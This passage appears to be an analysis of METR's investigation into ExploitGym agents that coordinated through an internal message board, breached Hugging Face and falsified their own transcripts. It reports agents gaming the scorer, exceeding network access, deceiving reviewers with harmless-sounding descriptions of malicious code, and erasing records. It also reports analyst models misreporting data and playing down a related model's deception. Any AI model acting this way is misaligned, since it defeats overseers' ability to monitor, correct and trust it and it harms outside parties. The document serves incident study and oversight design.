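The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. METR found very little reasoning about deceiving human readers, though some agents gave their changes to Hugging Face's code harmless-sounding descriptions. Several also aimed to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, but METR saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

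A successful falsification might leave no evidence. METR answers that a perfect forgery is far beyond these crude tests, so if agents had managed one, it would expect to see some intermediate cases too. This is sensible, but it relies on the search being able to find such cases. The search missed at least one of the falsifications METR already knew about, and an earlier search missed all of them, so the 7% should be read as a minimum.

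It also conflicts with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR writes that the falsified results appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a scoring model would have read the same transcripts. If OpenAI's monitors read them too, the statement may refer to other tampering attempts. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing which log its monitors read and what that log contains for the 96 transcripts.

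### How METR measured its coverage

METR received about 80 transcripts on its first visit and some 200 more later. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those.

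Three out of 15 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%, so the test showed only that a lot was probably missing. OpenAI searched harder and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It later invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected because they came from an ExploitGym run of either model between 7 and 13 July and mentioned the message board.

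METR repeated the test on the larger set. For each of 100 new messages, an AI agent searched every transcript for the action that wrote it, and tried other methods if that failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it identified the agent that wrote the message but not the action, mostly because of resets and transcripts that stop early. It could not trace the remaining message.

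METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With one failure in 100, the lower limit for the agents' share is about 95% at 95% confidence, so this sample supports at most about "over 95%". For the exact actions in the transcripts, the range is about 86% to 97%.

The test is also less likely to detect missing agents that sent few messages. Suppose the dataset lacked 50 agents that each sent five messages. Those 250 messages would be 0.4% of the 63,000, and a sample of 100 would contain none of them two times out of three. Agents that only read the board, or that communicated only through other channels, could not appear in the sample at all. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, and METR's searches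 suggest that little of it took place elsewhere.

Even so, this was the most valuable step in the investigation. METR discovered the successful falsifications only after it received the larger set. If it had accepted the first 285 transcripts as complete, its report would have left out one of its main findings.

### Reading the logs with a model that took part

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each, they would total about four billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 100 working years to read. A model could process that many in ten minutes at the speed OpenAI allowed by METR's last visit. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

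METR reports that one of these analysts left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and the team could check only some of them.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

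METR noticed no deliberate lie but is not confident that it would have noticed one. Errors of this kind would matter little for the number of messages, which simpler programs can count, but much more for the conclusions about the agents' motives and the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people. The evidence on those points is largely one model's interpretation of transcripts from itself and a closely related model. Having an unrelated open-weight model reread a few hundred transcripts on OpenAI's own machines would be an easy way to check it.

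### Signals that people saw

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, and its logs captured them.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
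| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | It took the server offline, blocked the known weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity involving Artifactory | It began stopping the tests within six hours |

The alert of 27 June is the most striking because the responders understood much of what they saw, including that agents were communicating through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. A better log would not have helped, because the people who had read the log had not passed on what they knew, or had not made its importance clear.

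Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended that run, but it would probably not have prevented the break-in two weeks later unless the June alert had also led someone to ask why agents kept attacking this server. When OpenAI found a much worse compromise on 5 July, it fixed the weakness it knew about and started again. Agents reached the internet about three hours after the first runs in METR's dataset began.

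Almost eight days passed between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation, and that alert concerned OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had detected the attack and cut off the agents within about two days of the first command.

### What OpenAI has changed

By the time it published its report on 26 August, OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the environment where agents run, and locked away the research model. It was also restricting network access across its research machines and moving risky code into stronger sandboxes.

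The changes most relevant to logs are wider monitoring of the chain of thought and time limits for handling alerts. OpenAI had mainly monitored the chain of thought when its staff used models for programming. It now also does so during reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models, and aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

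The rule about pausing may be the most important of these. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that an alert was real, but the test continued. Under the new rule, the test should have stopped if the alert had counted as severe enough to page anyone. OpenAI is still defining those severity levels and deciding who has the authority to halt a test. It is also developing tools to stop tests across the company and to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

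OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied, and gave no figure for false alarms. None of its announced changes addresses how long it keeps transcripts or adds a timestamp to each action.

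### A strong precedent or a narrow inquiry?

METR considers the investigation an excellent precedent, and there is a good case for this. No law clearly required OpenAI to let outsiders in, but it did so while its own investigation was still going on. It showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers. When METR reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI confirmed the problem using a larger sample and supplied more data. METR took no payment apart from the credits, and it published findings about the agents' motives and the falsified transcripts that fit badly with OpenAI's own account.

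The objection is that OpenAI set the investigation's limits. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the start of the message board in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how staff responded to the warnings. The team could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

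OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim quotations from the chain of thought to 30 and gave feedback on emphasis and tone. METR states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, it says, but it stands by its claims.

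OpenAI said it chose dates that run from when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory to the end of the attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for studying the attack but poor for studying why it happened, because agents had already been using the board for weeks by the first date, and an internal team had seen them do it.

The inquiry is a good example of how to find out what agents did and what reasons they gave, but it did not investigate OpenAI and should not be cited as if it had. The public has only OpenAI's word for why the test continued after 27 June and for what happened in the model's training. OpenAI found that agents had received rewards for probing their surroundings and that this probing increased over part of one training run. The finding reflects badly on OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it, but outsiders have not seen the transcripts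 behind it.

### The records that would have answered the open questions

| Open question | Record that would help | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| What did agents tell one another before 6 July? | The old server's storage | OpenAI says it preserved the storage |
| In what order did agents make their discoveries? | A time on every action, written by the recorder | Not in METR's transcripts; OpenAI recovered 20 exact times |
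| Did agents alter the message board? | Copies stored elsewhere before 13 July | None reported |
| Did METR miss any falsified tool calls? | A separate log of the commands that really ran, kept out of the agents' reach | Unclear |
| Why did many agents stop at once on 12 July? | The log of the program that starts and stops runs | Not reported |
| Would the agents have joined if they had known how the scorer worked? | The research model and snapshots of its runs, for replays | OpenAI has the model in restricted storage |
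| Why did the test continue after 27 June? | The responders' notes and messages | Not published |

Some of these records would have been very easy to keep. Timestamps for a million actions, at eight bytes each, take up eight megabytes, and saving them would have meant METR didn't need to reconstruct them. Copying the message board daily would have taken only a little more effort, though someone would first have had to know that the board existed.

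At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had also stopped. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know which. One line in a scheduling log could show whether a person, a time limit or a crash was responsible, and so whether the attack faded because somebody intervened or only by luck.

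To answer the question about the scorer, investigators could replay runs from just before agents joined the attack and tell some copies of the research model how the scorer worked. OpenAI sensibly deactivated the model to contain it but kept the weights, so the test is still possible under supervision in a sealed environment.

The question about the 27 June decision is the only one of these that cannot be answered from records of the agents' behaviour. Answering it requires knowing what the on-call staff saw, whom they told and why they thought the test could go on. OpenAI could publish any notes they made about this at the time, but if they made none, the answer depends on what they remember.
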